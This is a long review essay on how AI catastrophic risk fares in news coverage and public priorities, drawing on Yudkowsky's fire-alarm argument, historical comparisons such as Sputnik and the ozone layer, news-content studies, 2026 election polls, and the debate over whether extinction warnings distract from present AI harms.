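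There are plenty of yes-or-no facts about AI. Computers can now beat the best human players at chess and Go, and they can create art. According to the explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, people once proposed each of these as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, was close. AI systems then passed these milestones without wide agreement that AGI was close. Presenting progress in AI as yes-or-no facts probably does make it look more sudden. But these milestones are achievements, whereas a lake that no longer freezes is a loss in itself. A graph with the same effect for AI risk would have to show whether people had lost control of an AI system each year, and people would first have to agree on what counted. Liu and colleagues also asked for ratings right after people saw the graph, so the results don't show whether the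 impression lasts or whether an editor would print the graph.

### Smoke in the room

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) offers an explanation for why such milestones don't move people to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned about AI risk for many years, begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students answered a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors told to seem unconcerned. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

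If the three students in each group had decided independently, each with a 75% chance of acting, at least one would have acted in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone acted in only three of the eight groups. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky over nothing, so each student tries to seem calm while checking on the other two, who also look calm. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

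A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish because it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has too. This works even though an alarm is poor evidence of a fire. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence, and Yudkowsky can't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire.

Yudkowsky claims that nothing will serve as a fire alarm for AGI before AGI exists, because people will be able to explain away every earlier sign. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought. Some researchers say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it, or when their own work stops feeling difficult. Yudkowsky thinks both signs would come too late to be useful.

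Yudkowsky doesn't expect experts to give a reliable warning. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky also describes a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI wouldn't do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. In a survey he cites, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but a 50% chance that every *occupation* would be automated within 121 years.

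One reader replied on LessWrong that the 121-year group had first been asked when machines would take over particular occupations. They gave late dates for those, and may have felt obliged to give a later one for all occupations together. This makes the gap less absurd but hardly makes the forecasts more trustworthy. Another reader thought people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to, so training might matter more than finding a perfect signal. Some advocates have since proposed building an alarm for AI.

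A third objection is that fires are common and familiar, but nobody has ever seen an AGI, so people who don't react to signs of one may be unconvinced rather than embarrassed. Latané and Darley could separate these explanations because they also tested students alone. A similar test for AI would compare what people say anonymously with what they say in front of colleagues. The closest evidence is the joint submission to the international consultation that left out specific risks. That does look like fear of standing out, at least among people who were already worried.

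The computer scientist Oren Etzioni thinks that "canaries", early achievements that show AI is becoming dangerous, will give people enough time to respond. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objects that there may not be enough time between these achievements and AGI. Yudkowsky would add that people also have to agree that a warning sign has appeared.

In his essay, he imagined the heads of major research groups dismissing the danger almost to the end, but the heads of some leading AI companies now predict superintelligence within a few years. Their predictions still haven't produced agreement, partly because people suspect hype, as the officials who asked about Mythos did.

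Yudkowsky's argument about fear of embarrassment concerns people who put off working on AI safety, and it fits journalists less well. The first student to leave a smoke-filled room risks looking silly, but an editor gains by publishing a story first. Fear of embarrassment therefore better explains why readers and ministries fail to react to a story than why newspapers fail to print it.

### Warnings without clear steps

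A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum about warning shots and "epistemological collapse" argues that signs of progress in AI have become harder to recognise. Its example of a warning that worked is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Most Americans vaguely knew about the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs and the missile test that August, but were not much troubled. Sputnik made them see what those facts meant, and within a year Congress had passed a major education act.

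The author doubts that AI can still produce a moment like Sputnik. Anyone could recognise ChatGPT's release as a step forward, but improvements now come with each new model, often only months apart, and someone who only reads the headlines sees steady progress. The author compares this to watching a racing car from beside the track, where 150 and 400 miles an hour look the same. People also get their news from feeds that differ with their politics, so a warning may be "drowned in noise" before it registers. Their fears about AI vary too, from extinction to the loss of human creativity, whereas Americans in 1957 shared a fear of the Soviet Union.

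The point about many fears fits Galtung and Ruge's view that journalists prefer events with one clear meaning. The point about small steps is plausible, but the author doesn't measure how many people noticed earlier advances. Sputnik also fits Yudkowsky's theory poorly, because it alarmed the public even though the authorities didn't agree about it. An American admiral dismissed it as a lump of iron that almost anyone could have launched. A disputed sign can evidently alarm people if they already fear what it points to. As the author concedes, it may also prompt the wrong response. Americans responded to Sputnik by racing the Soviet Union, and an alarming advance in AI could make governments speed up AI development.

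### Ozone and the year 2000

Some slow, technical problems have won wide attention. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Although nobody had yet measured any such loss, many Americans stopped buying the spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned most aerosols that used CFCs. In 1985 British scientists reported a steep fall in ozone over Antarctica each spring, and satellite images soon showed the "hole". In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs.

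Early warnings about the ozone layer attracted attention when they were based only on theory, before there was a disaster or a picture to show. But they linked a familiar product, spray deodorant, to a familiar disease, skin cancer. Readers could grasp the danger in a sentence and respond that afternoon by buying a roll-on instead. The ozone hole later provided a picture, and scientists could settle much of the argument by measuring the atmosphere. Warnings about AI are also based on theory, but people can't prevent a catastrophe by giving up an everyday product, and nobody knows how to measure how close one is.

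The year-2000 bug was at least as technical. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Few people had seen a failure, but everyone knew when failures would come. Editors could plan for the date, and programmers could demonstrate the problem by setting a computer's clock forward. The date also acted much like Yudkowsky's fire alarm, since a manager who asked for money to fix the bug knew that other managers were doing the same. Hardly anyone had a reason to oppose the repairs, as companies wanted their computers to keep working. By contrast, forecasts of when AI might become dangerous differ by decades, and the precautions could require companies to delay the products they are competing to build.

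Ozone loss and the year-2000 bug are well known because they got attention, so they can't prove which of their features attracted it. Finding out would require comparing them with slow problems that also had a striking picture or a deadline but were still ignored. When the year-2000 bug caused only minor failures on 1 January 2000, some people credited the programmers, while others decided that the danger had never been real.

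## Has AI risk been crowded out of the news and of people's priorities?

Catastrophic risk makes up a small part of the news about AI, but there is little evidence that other news has crowded it out. Americans rarely mention AI when pollsters ask them to name the country's biggest problem, yet 44% of registered voters say it is very important to their vote when asked about it directly. Gun policy shows the same pattern after decades of coverage, so AI's low place among people's priorities doesn't by itself show that something crowded it out.

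### How often the news mentions catastrophe

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counted the dangers that appeared in AI news from 27 countries. The researchers searched GDELT, a database of online news, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related terms, and found 1.2 million. They kept only articles from national news outlets with a rating for political bias, which left 163,314. About three-quarters of these were unavailable because of paywalls and dead links, leaving a final sample of 42,853 articles from 168 outlets.

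The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to list the harms described in the articles. It found harms in 16,312 articles, an average of three per article. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms into categories by hand, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the articles that described a harm. This category covers human extinction, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that acts against human interests. It is slightly narrower than AI risk, because an article about a chatbot that explains how to build a biological weapon was classed as "content safety" instead. Societal harms, mostly economic damage and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal harms, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, in 32.9%. Of the six reported categories, only environmental harm, at 1.86%, was rarer than existential risk.

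These percentages cover only articles that described a harm. Of all 42,853 articles, about 1,180, or 2.8%, mentioned existential risk. Someone who read one of these articles a day would come across existential risk about ten times a year and societal harms about 70 times.

Even ten is a high estimate, because an article counted if it had one sentence about extinction, even if it was a long article about something else. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own, they found that it had put 14.6% of the harms into a plainly wrong category. Such mistakes matter most for a rare category. If GPT-4o wrongly labelled just one in a hundred of the other 46,000 or so harms as existential, it would have added more than 450 false cases. It may also have missed real ones, since the researchers accepted any category in which it found at least 70% of the harms that people had put there.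 The 7% figure is best read as somewhere between a few percent and about ten percent.

Another problem is that newspapers with paywalls are missing from much of the sample, and they may cover AI differently from free ones.

Still, the count shows that editors have not excluded existential risk. It appeared in 7% of the articles, which is arguably more than research on news values would suggest for a danger with no victims and few events. Discrimination by AI systems, which has identifiable victims, appeared in 13.0%, less than twice as many. Existential risk appeared almost four times as often as environmental harm, which is also happening now.

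The 7% figure can't show whether other news has crowded out AI risk. AI risk might get the same share with no competition, or other stories might have taken most of the space it would otherwise have had. Telling which is true requires comparing busy and quiet news periods, as Eisensee and Strömberg did.

### Two kinds of outlet, two kinds of danger

Right-leaning outlets in the 27-country sample mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. By region, English-language outlets in Europe and the Middle East mentioned it most often, in 9.0% of their articles, and those in Africa mentioned it least often.

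*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines the political difference more closely in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It draws on the same database and months as the larger study, so the two are not independent. The researchers sorted the harms described in 12,385 articles using a different scheme, from an MIT repository that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o classified harms much more accurately with this scheme, scoring 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.60 in the larger study.

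The MIT scheme has no separate top-level category for existential risk. The nearest is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. That category also includes systems that simply don't work well, such as unreliable chatbots, so the 20.0% includes many articles that aren't about existential risk.

Left-leaning American outlets mostly used that category for unreliable systems. One article complained that ChatGPT has no real moral compass and relies on crude guardrails that users can easily break. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and the loss of human control. The researchers base this contrast on examples and don't give a percentage for it. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets.

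Extinction wasn't the main AI danger in conservative news, however. Misuse of AI appeared in 43.1% of the right-leaning articles, and discrimination and toxic content in 36.1%, more than in any other group of outlets. Much of this concerned political bias, such as claims that the government would use AI to push a leftist agenda, or that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote more often about inequality, jobs and the environment (36.7% of articles, against 25.7% on the right). When they covered misuse, they worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

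When a conservative and a liberal both say that the news is full of AI's dangers, they may therefore have quite different dangers in mind. This is a problem for advocates who want the public to share a single alarm about AI, whether or not one danger crowds out another.

### From 2023 to 2026

Fear of losing control of AI was in the news long before ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a paper on how people make sense of AI, describes a 2017 study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*. They found growing concern about loss of control, together with hope that AI would improve healthcare. The paper also describes a later study that identified four narratives in AI news, including existential risk and "effective accelerationism", the view that AI should advance as fast as possible.

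The totals from the 27-country study can't confirm Wilson's impression that AI risk faded from the news after 2023, because they combine most of a year before ChatGPT's release, the excitement of 2023 and the first ten months of 2024. But the researchers collected the articles day by day, so a monthly count from the same data could show whether coverage peaked in 2023 and then fell.

Such a count should include the number of articles on AI risk as well as their share of AI coverage, because several studies that Allaham and colleagues cite found a sharp rise in AI coverage overall. Someone who follows AI closely, as Wilson does, would probably notice a falling share even if the number of articles had not fallen.

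*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) measures the annual share of *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI-related risks through the end of 2025, a period that includes the supposed lull. The share was low before 2016, and the paper describes AI risk as a "prominent, persistent, and measurable topic in public attention" since then. This can easily be compatible with Wilson's impression, though the two seem opposed. The paper is about share prices, so it looks for news of AI-related risks and their economic implications. News of a lawsuit against an AI company or a new regulation could matter a great deal to investors without mentioning catastrophe.

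AI news has also become more negative. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a study of how stories about AI differ between regions, cites earlier research that found this trend and found North American news more negative than news elsewhere. Its subtitle refers to a "cautionary bias" in North American coverage. Enthusiastic business news has therefore probably not crowded out every warning. But negative news includes articles about job losses as well as extinction, so the change in tone doesn't mean that AI risk in particular received more attention.

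By the autumn of 2026, AI had become an issue in American elections, mainly because of data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. This is good evidence that AI had returned to public debate, but much weaker evidence that the risk of extinction or loss of control had, since most of the argument was about whether to build data centres nearby.

### When OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman

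Wilson gives the best-known example of AI news displacing AI risk, OpenAI's firing of Altman in November 2023. The story was newsworthy in itself. The company dismissed Altman on a Friday and brought him back within a week, and in between most of its staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

This counts as displacement only if there was a safety story for reporters to miss, and the board gave them little evidence of one. Its announcement accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the directors and gave no safety reason for removing him. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive that weekend, wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Reporters would have been guessing if they had presented the affair as a fight about extinction.

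Wilson has a stronger case when he says that reporters neglected governance. OpenAI was unusual because a nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. The board had now used its power to dismiss Altman and lost within days. Whatever the board's reasons, reporters could have explained why it had that power, and they would have had to discuss the belief that AI might be dangerous.

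To find out how much of the coverage did this, a researcher would have to sort the articles into three groups: company dispute, who should control AI, and danger. Many articles belong in more than one group, so the result could depend on the rule for classifying them. Under the rule in the 27-country study, a long profile of Altman counts as coverage of existential risk if it includes one line about directors who feared that AI might threaten humanity. By that rule, the affair may well have increased coverage of AI risk. A stricter rule that counted only headlines would probably make the affair look like purely a business story.

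Even with the articles sorted, we would need a count from the weeks before to show that AI risk had been crowded out. The number of articles mentioning AI risk may well have held steady or risen, because technology reporters had to mention safety to explain the board's motives.

### What voters say when a pollster names AI

Before the 2026 midterm elections, Pew Research Center asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, published on 8 October 2026). AI ranked eleventh, with 44% calling it "very important". That was level with gun policy and abortion, and slightly ahead of the environment and climate policy. The economy came first with 84%, followed by the future of democracy (73%) and healthcare (68%).

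An AP-NORC poll, by the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, gave a similar result with a different question. Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* reports that about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for the next Congress. About as many wanted investigating the Trump administration to be a high priority, compared with about eight in ten for lowering the cost of living and seven in ten for ending the war with Iran.

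Pew found that 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates called AI very important, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. Part of this 20-point gap isn't specific to AI, because Democrats rated most issues as more important in 2026. Their figures averaged 13 points higher than Republicans' across Pew's 16 issues. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports the same tendency in a Gallup poll from late October, in which the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. The gap on AI is larger than the 13-point average in Pew's survey, but far smaller than the 51-point gap on climate.

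None of these questions mentions catastrophe, so a voter who calls AI very important may be thinking about extinction, her children's homework or her job. According to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), 27% of American workers worried in 2026 that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The 44% figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of voters who put AI *risk* among their important issues, and the true share could be far lower. YouGov did ask about extinction in 2025, but didn't ask people to weigh that concern against anything else.

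### What they say when nobody mentions it

In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults by telephone to name the country's most important problem. Gallup has no separate category for AI. The nearest, "advancement of computers/technology", received less than 0.5% of the answers, or fewer than six people's. Between January and July, the category reached 1% only once, in April. The 1% that CeSIA's head quotes is therefore about the highest share AI has had, not its usual share.

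Gallup may have recorded some answers about AI under other headings, but these can't add much to the total. Only 1% of respondents named unemployment, and another 4% gave non-economic answers that fitted none of Gallup's categories. Even if all of these respondents had AI in mind, the total for AI would be under 6%.

People could name more than one problem, but most didn't. The July percentages add up to 133, an average of about one and a third answers per person. The table compares Gallup's results with Pew's for issues that both asked about or recorded. The categories match only roughly, and Pew polled only registered voters, while Gallup polled adults in general.

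| Issue | "Very important" to vote (Pew, October 2026) | Most important problem (Gallup, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 84% | 28% |
| Healthcare | 68% | 4% |
| Education | 62% | 2% |
| Immigration | 59% | 12% |
| Violent crime | 52% | 2% |
| Abortion | 46% | 1% |
| Gun policy | 45% | under 0.5% |
| AI | 44% | under 0.5% |
| Environment and climate | 41% | 1% |

Apart from the economy and immigration, every issue in the table, including AI, drops from 40% or more to a few percent or less when people have to think of it themselves. This is true even of education, which everyone already knows about. The gap between concern about AI and its place in Gallup's list is therefore not a sign of something peculiar to AI, such as poor coverage or a failure to explain the danger, though advocates often present it that way.

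The table also weakens Leicht's argument that politicians gain little from an issue so low on voters' lists. Hardly anyone in Gallup's table names guns or abortion either, yet American politicians pay close attention to both, partly because organised groups of voters will reward or punish them over a single issue. AI risk lacks a large group of this kind, which may matter more than its low score in the table.

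### AI in the midterm elections

Data centres turned AI into an election issue in 2026. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed. In October, 61% of registered voters told Pew Research Center that they disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8% liked them. Democrats felt more strongly, but three times as many Republicans disliked such leaders as liked them.

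Exit polls suggest that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres a central part of their campaigns.

"A major factor" is a fairly low bar, however. In the early results of the same exit poll, CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The same two issues led a separate election-day survey for the Associated Press. About four in ten voters named the economy and three in ten named democracy,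 leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined, according to the figures in a Romanian news report, Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump. Sondaj AP în ziua alegerilor*.

AI was therefore one of many issues that voters cared about in the midterms, and their concerns about it had little to do with catastrophe. Earlier CBS News polling had found that people who doubted the benefits of a local data centre were thinking of the environment and the strain on resources. A data centre has much of what AI risk lacks as a news story, including a specific location, a builder, neighbours who will turn up to object, and candidates who can promise to stop it.

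Voters' views on AI and data centres were related, though. Most thought that AI did more harm than good, and those voters tended to oppose a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. A general distrust of AI may make people oppose data centres, or a fight over a local data centre may turn them against AI, and an exit poll can't show which. The first explanation would be more useful to advocates, because it would mean that opposition to data centres comes from a wider unease that they could address.

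### Why do so few people name AI?

AI may rank at the bottom of Gallup's table because other issues draw people's attention away from it, because people don't know about the danger, or because they know about it and have decided that other things matter more. These explanations differ in what else they predict.

Displacement by other issues can't fully explain why AI is a low priority for voters, because it ranked low even when issues didn't have to compete. Pew let voters rate as many of 16 issues "very important" as they liked. The average Democratic voter gave that rating to about nine issues and the average Republican voter to about seven, but AI still came eleventh, and more than half of voters didn't rate it very important.

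Gallup's monthly figures provide a rougher test. From May to July 2026, the share of Americans who named an economic problem fell from 37% to 28%. Over the same period, immigration rose from 8% to 12% and complaints about the government from 26% to 28%, while technology stayed below half a percent. If economic worries had been crowding out AI, mentions of AI should have risen as those worries eased. Two months is a short time, and rounding would hide a small change, but it looks as though people who stop worrying about the economy turn to several other problems before AI.

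Other issues could still displace AI risk through the news, as in Zhu's model, if they take up coverage that would have drawn more people to the issue. The polls can't test this because they don't record what respondents had read.

There is some reason to doubt that more coverage of extinction would be enough to make people give AI higher priority. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, yet Republican voters care less about AI than Democratic voters. If coverage of extinction strongly influenced how important people think AI is, Republicans should care more. The comparison is loose, since the articles come from 27 countries and end two years before Pew's poll, and many people read news that doesn't match their politics. Party loyalty could also hide a real effect of coverage.

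Lack of awareness is harder to assess, because people can learn of a danger from the poll question itself. Some of those who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction may never have thought about it before being asked. Most Americans have evidently heard of AI, or they wouldn't have such firm views on data centres. But Ruthenis could be right that few of them know the argument for AI risk, and nothing in these polls contradicts him.

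Climate change shows that awareness alone doesn't make people name an issue as the most important problem. Nearly everyone has heard of climate change, and scientists have explained it for decades, but 1% of Americans name the environment as the most important problem. AI risk could become just as familiar without rising in Gallup's table. If opinion on AI risk also followed opinion on climate change in other ways, many voters would care about it without naming it first, and most of them would belong to one party. Among Democratic voters, 66% call climate policy very important, compared with 15% of Republicans.

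That leaves the possibility that people have weighed AI against other problems and ranked it lower. The AP-NORC story quotes a voter who reasons this way about a different issue, holding Donald Trump to account. Arthur Brown, a 71-year-old Democrat in Mississippi, would like that to happen, but he wants Congress to work on the economy and prices first. He feels less urgency about Trump because the president has only two years left, and Brown expects that "eventually down the road, justice will come".

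Many people may see AI as a real danger that can wait until they can afford their groceries. The polls don't show how many, because people who have considered AI and ranked it below other problems give the same answers as people who haven't thought about it. Pollsters could tell the two groups apart by asking people who didn't name AI what they think could go wrong with it, and then why they put other problems first. An advocate would need to offer evidence about timing to someone who describes a loss of control but says it is decades away, and to explain the argument from the start to someone who can't think of anything beyond bad homework.

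## Do warnings of extinction crowd out other harms of AI?

Some researchers who study bias, surveillance and other AI harms reverse Wilson's complaint, and argue that talk of extinction takes attention away from people whom AI already hurts. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, made this case in an October 2023 essay, available from AIPressRoom as *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*. She writes that calling hypothetical catastrophes more important than existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

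Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, made much the same argument that year, saying that people who spend all their time anticipating the future won't fix the problems they know about today (Concordia, *A Conversation with Sir Nick Clegg, President of Global Affairs of Meta*). But while Buolamwini wants legislators to act on present harms, Clegg wanted them to hold back. He warned against premature calls for regulation and likened fears about AI to earlier panics about video games and the bicycle (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears...*). The distraction argument suits both people who want more regulation and people who want less, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is true.

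Part of the disagreement is about the size of the risk. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks it very unlikely that AI will destroy humanity, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote her complaint that the idea takes focus away from what matters now. Someone who puts the risk near zero will think an article about it wastes space, even if it only replaced an article about football. The crowding-out claim is narrower, because it is true only if the warnings take attention from other AI harms in particular.

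### A side effect or a strategy?

Warnings of extinction could distract from other harms of AI without anyone intending it. In *AI Safety Summit*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh describes how this could have happened at the summit that Sunak's government held in November 2023. Catastrophes appeal to journalists, and well-meaning technologists would rather discuss the newest systems than the duller question of how an algorithm decides welfare claims. Marsh also points to a gap in funding. Technology companies spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while a leading fund for European civil-society groups spent about €2 million on advocacy. The companies can afford far more lobbying, but they were lobbying about much more than extinction.

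The June 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* proposes another mechanism, in which governments that believe AI could become all-powerful compete to develop it, bringing technology companies investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation because it attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, though readers can judge the argument on its merits.

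Other critics think that AI companies mean to distract from present harms. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, write that corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Kayser-Bril (2026), in another AlgorithmWatch article, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm in the 1950s by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies warn of something far worse in the future, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control their own systems.

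His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. Some executives called for a pause in March 2023, but none of them paused. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated a statement on extinction that industry leaders had signed, then praised the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

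The sequence fits a deliberate strategy, but it has other possible explanations. ChatGPT came out between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, so officials had a new reason to worry. An executive who fears AI might still refuse to pause while competitors carry on. Kayser-Bril himself doubts there was a secret agreement and thinks executives more likely saw how well the message worked and kept using it.

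The industry didn't have one consistent message, either. Clegg played the danger down, and so did Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd...’*). Hogg quotes Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, who suspected that many large companies would be glad not to compete with open-source models. Hinton replied that he had left Google so he could speak freely about extinction.

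Hinton's reply is good evidence that he is sincere, but sincere people can still be useful to a company. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark, believes that most of those who signed the extinction statement meant it. He still expects companies to gain, because workshops on extinction cost them far less than repairing biased products, and because "Doomsaying is great marketing". An outsider would probably need internal documents to tell whether companies intended this benefit or it was a side effect. The harm to other causes depends only on whether the warnings draw attention away from them, which is easier to study.

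### Five headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make readers less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered each experiment, putting their hypotheses on record in advance.

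One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in style or political slant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later studies also asked how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

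The extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe. Ratings of AI's capability to cause one rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effects on ratings of *present* harms. Its last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

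| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
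| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is statistically significant. The one decrease narrowly misses significance and could reflect a distraction effect, since a biased algorithm may seem less serious next to human extinction. The third study was larger and found no such decrease, but all its participants were American, so it doesn't show whether the decrease would recur among British people, who made up half of the earlier sample. The experiments are good evidence against a large effect on opinion and weaker evidence against a small one.

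In the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were picturing extinction. Perhaps they had something vaguer in mind, or thought both deserved a score near the top of the scale.

A LessWrong post about the research, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, claims that the extinction headlines clearly made people more concerned about present harms. Only the first row of the table gives this claim much support. The post also quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan saying he was wrong about the distraction argument, but he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out.

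### What a survey can't test

In a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of one about biased hiring software, so readers never see the second story and can't become worried by it. Comparing people who read headlines about extinction with people who read nothing doesn't measure this effect. Participants also saw the headlines only once. Like Pew's voters, they could rate every danger highly, whereas editors and legislators have to choose which stories to print and which bills to debate.

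*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the result as evidence about individuals but leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise says only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Extinction can't have taken much newspaper space from other harms if it appeared in only about 7% of the articles that described any harm.

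### Searches, grants and laws

The pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement all brought AI risk publicity in spring 2023. Late that year, someone who works in AI governance used evidence other than surveys to check, in a forum post, whether other AI harms had lost attention since. The author considered each piece of evidence weak on its own, and described themselves as closer to the people who worry about extinction.

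President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". But at the British summit, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers argued that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

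The author then examined Google searches for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright, and researchers and organisations known for work on present harms. Searches for 11 of them had risen since the spring. But searches for AI in general had also risen, so the author used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI. In the model, interest in extinction increased searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and reduced searches for copyright and "AI ethics". For the other ten topics, the effect could have been zero.

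The post claims that interest in present harms did not suffer, and names only copyright as a possible exception. But its estimate for "AI ethics" is also negative, at −0.1 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.24 to −0.02). The effect is small, and the estimate may be wrong because it rests on the assumption that no unmeasured event, such as a congressional hearing covering both deepfakes and extinction, affects both kinds of search.

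Several critics of the extinction warnings also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring. This is weak evidence that the harms they study got more attention, because reporters writing about extinction often need a sceptic to quote. Being quoted in that role could make Bender better known without anyone learning more about discrimination.

The figures on funding are more persuasive, because they show that foundations were still giving money for work on present harms after the warnings. The Ford Foundation's 2021 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was worth about $114,000 a year, and its grant of August 2023 about $443,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so these decisions may have begun before the warnings, and nobody knows how much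 the foundations would have given if there had been no warnings.

The author's last comparison was with the environment. The share of deaths caused by air pollution has fallen worldwide over three decades, despite the attention given to climate change, but the author admits that it could have fallen even if that attention was a distraction.

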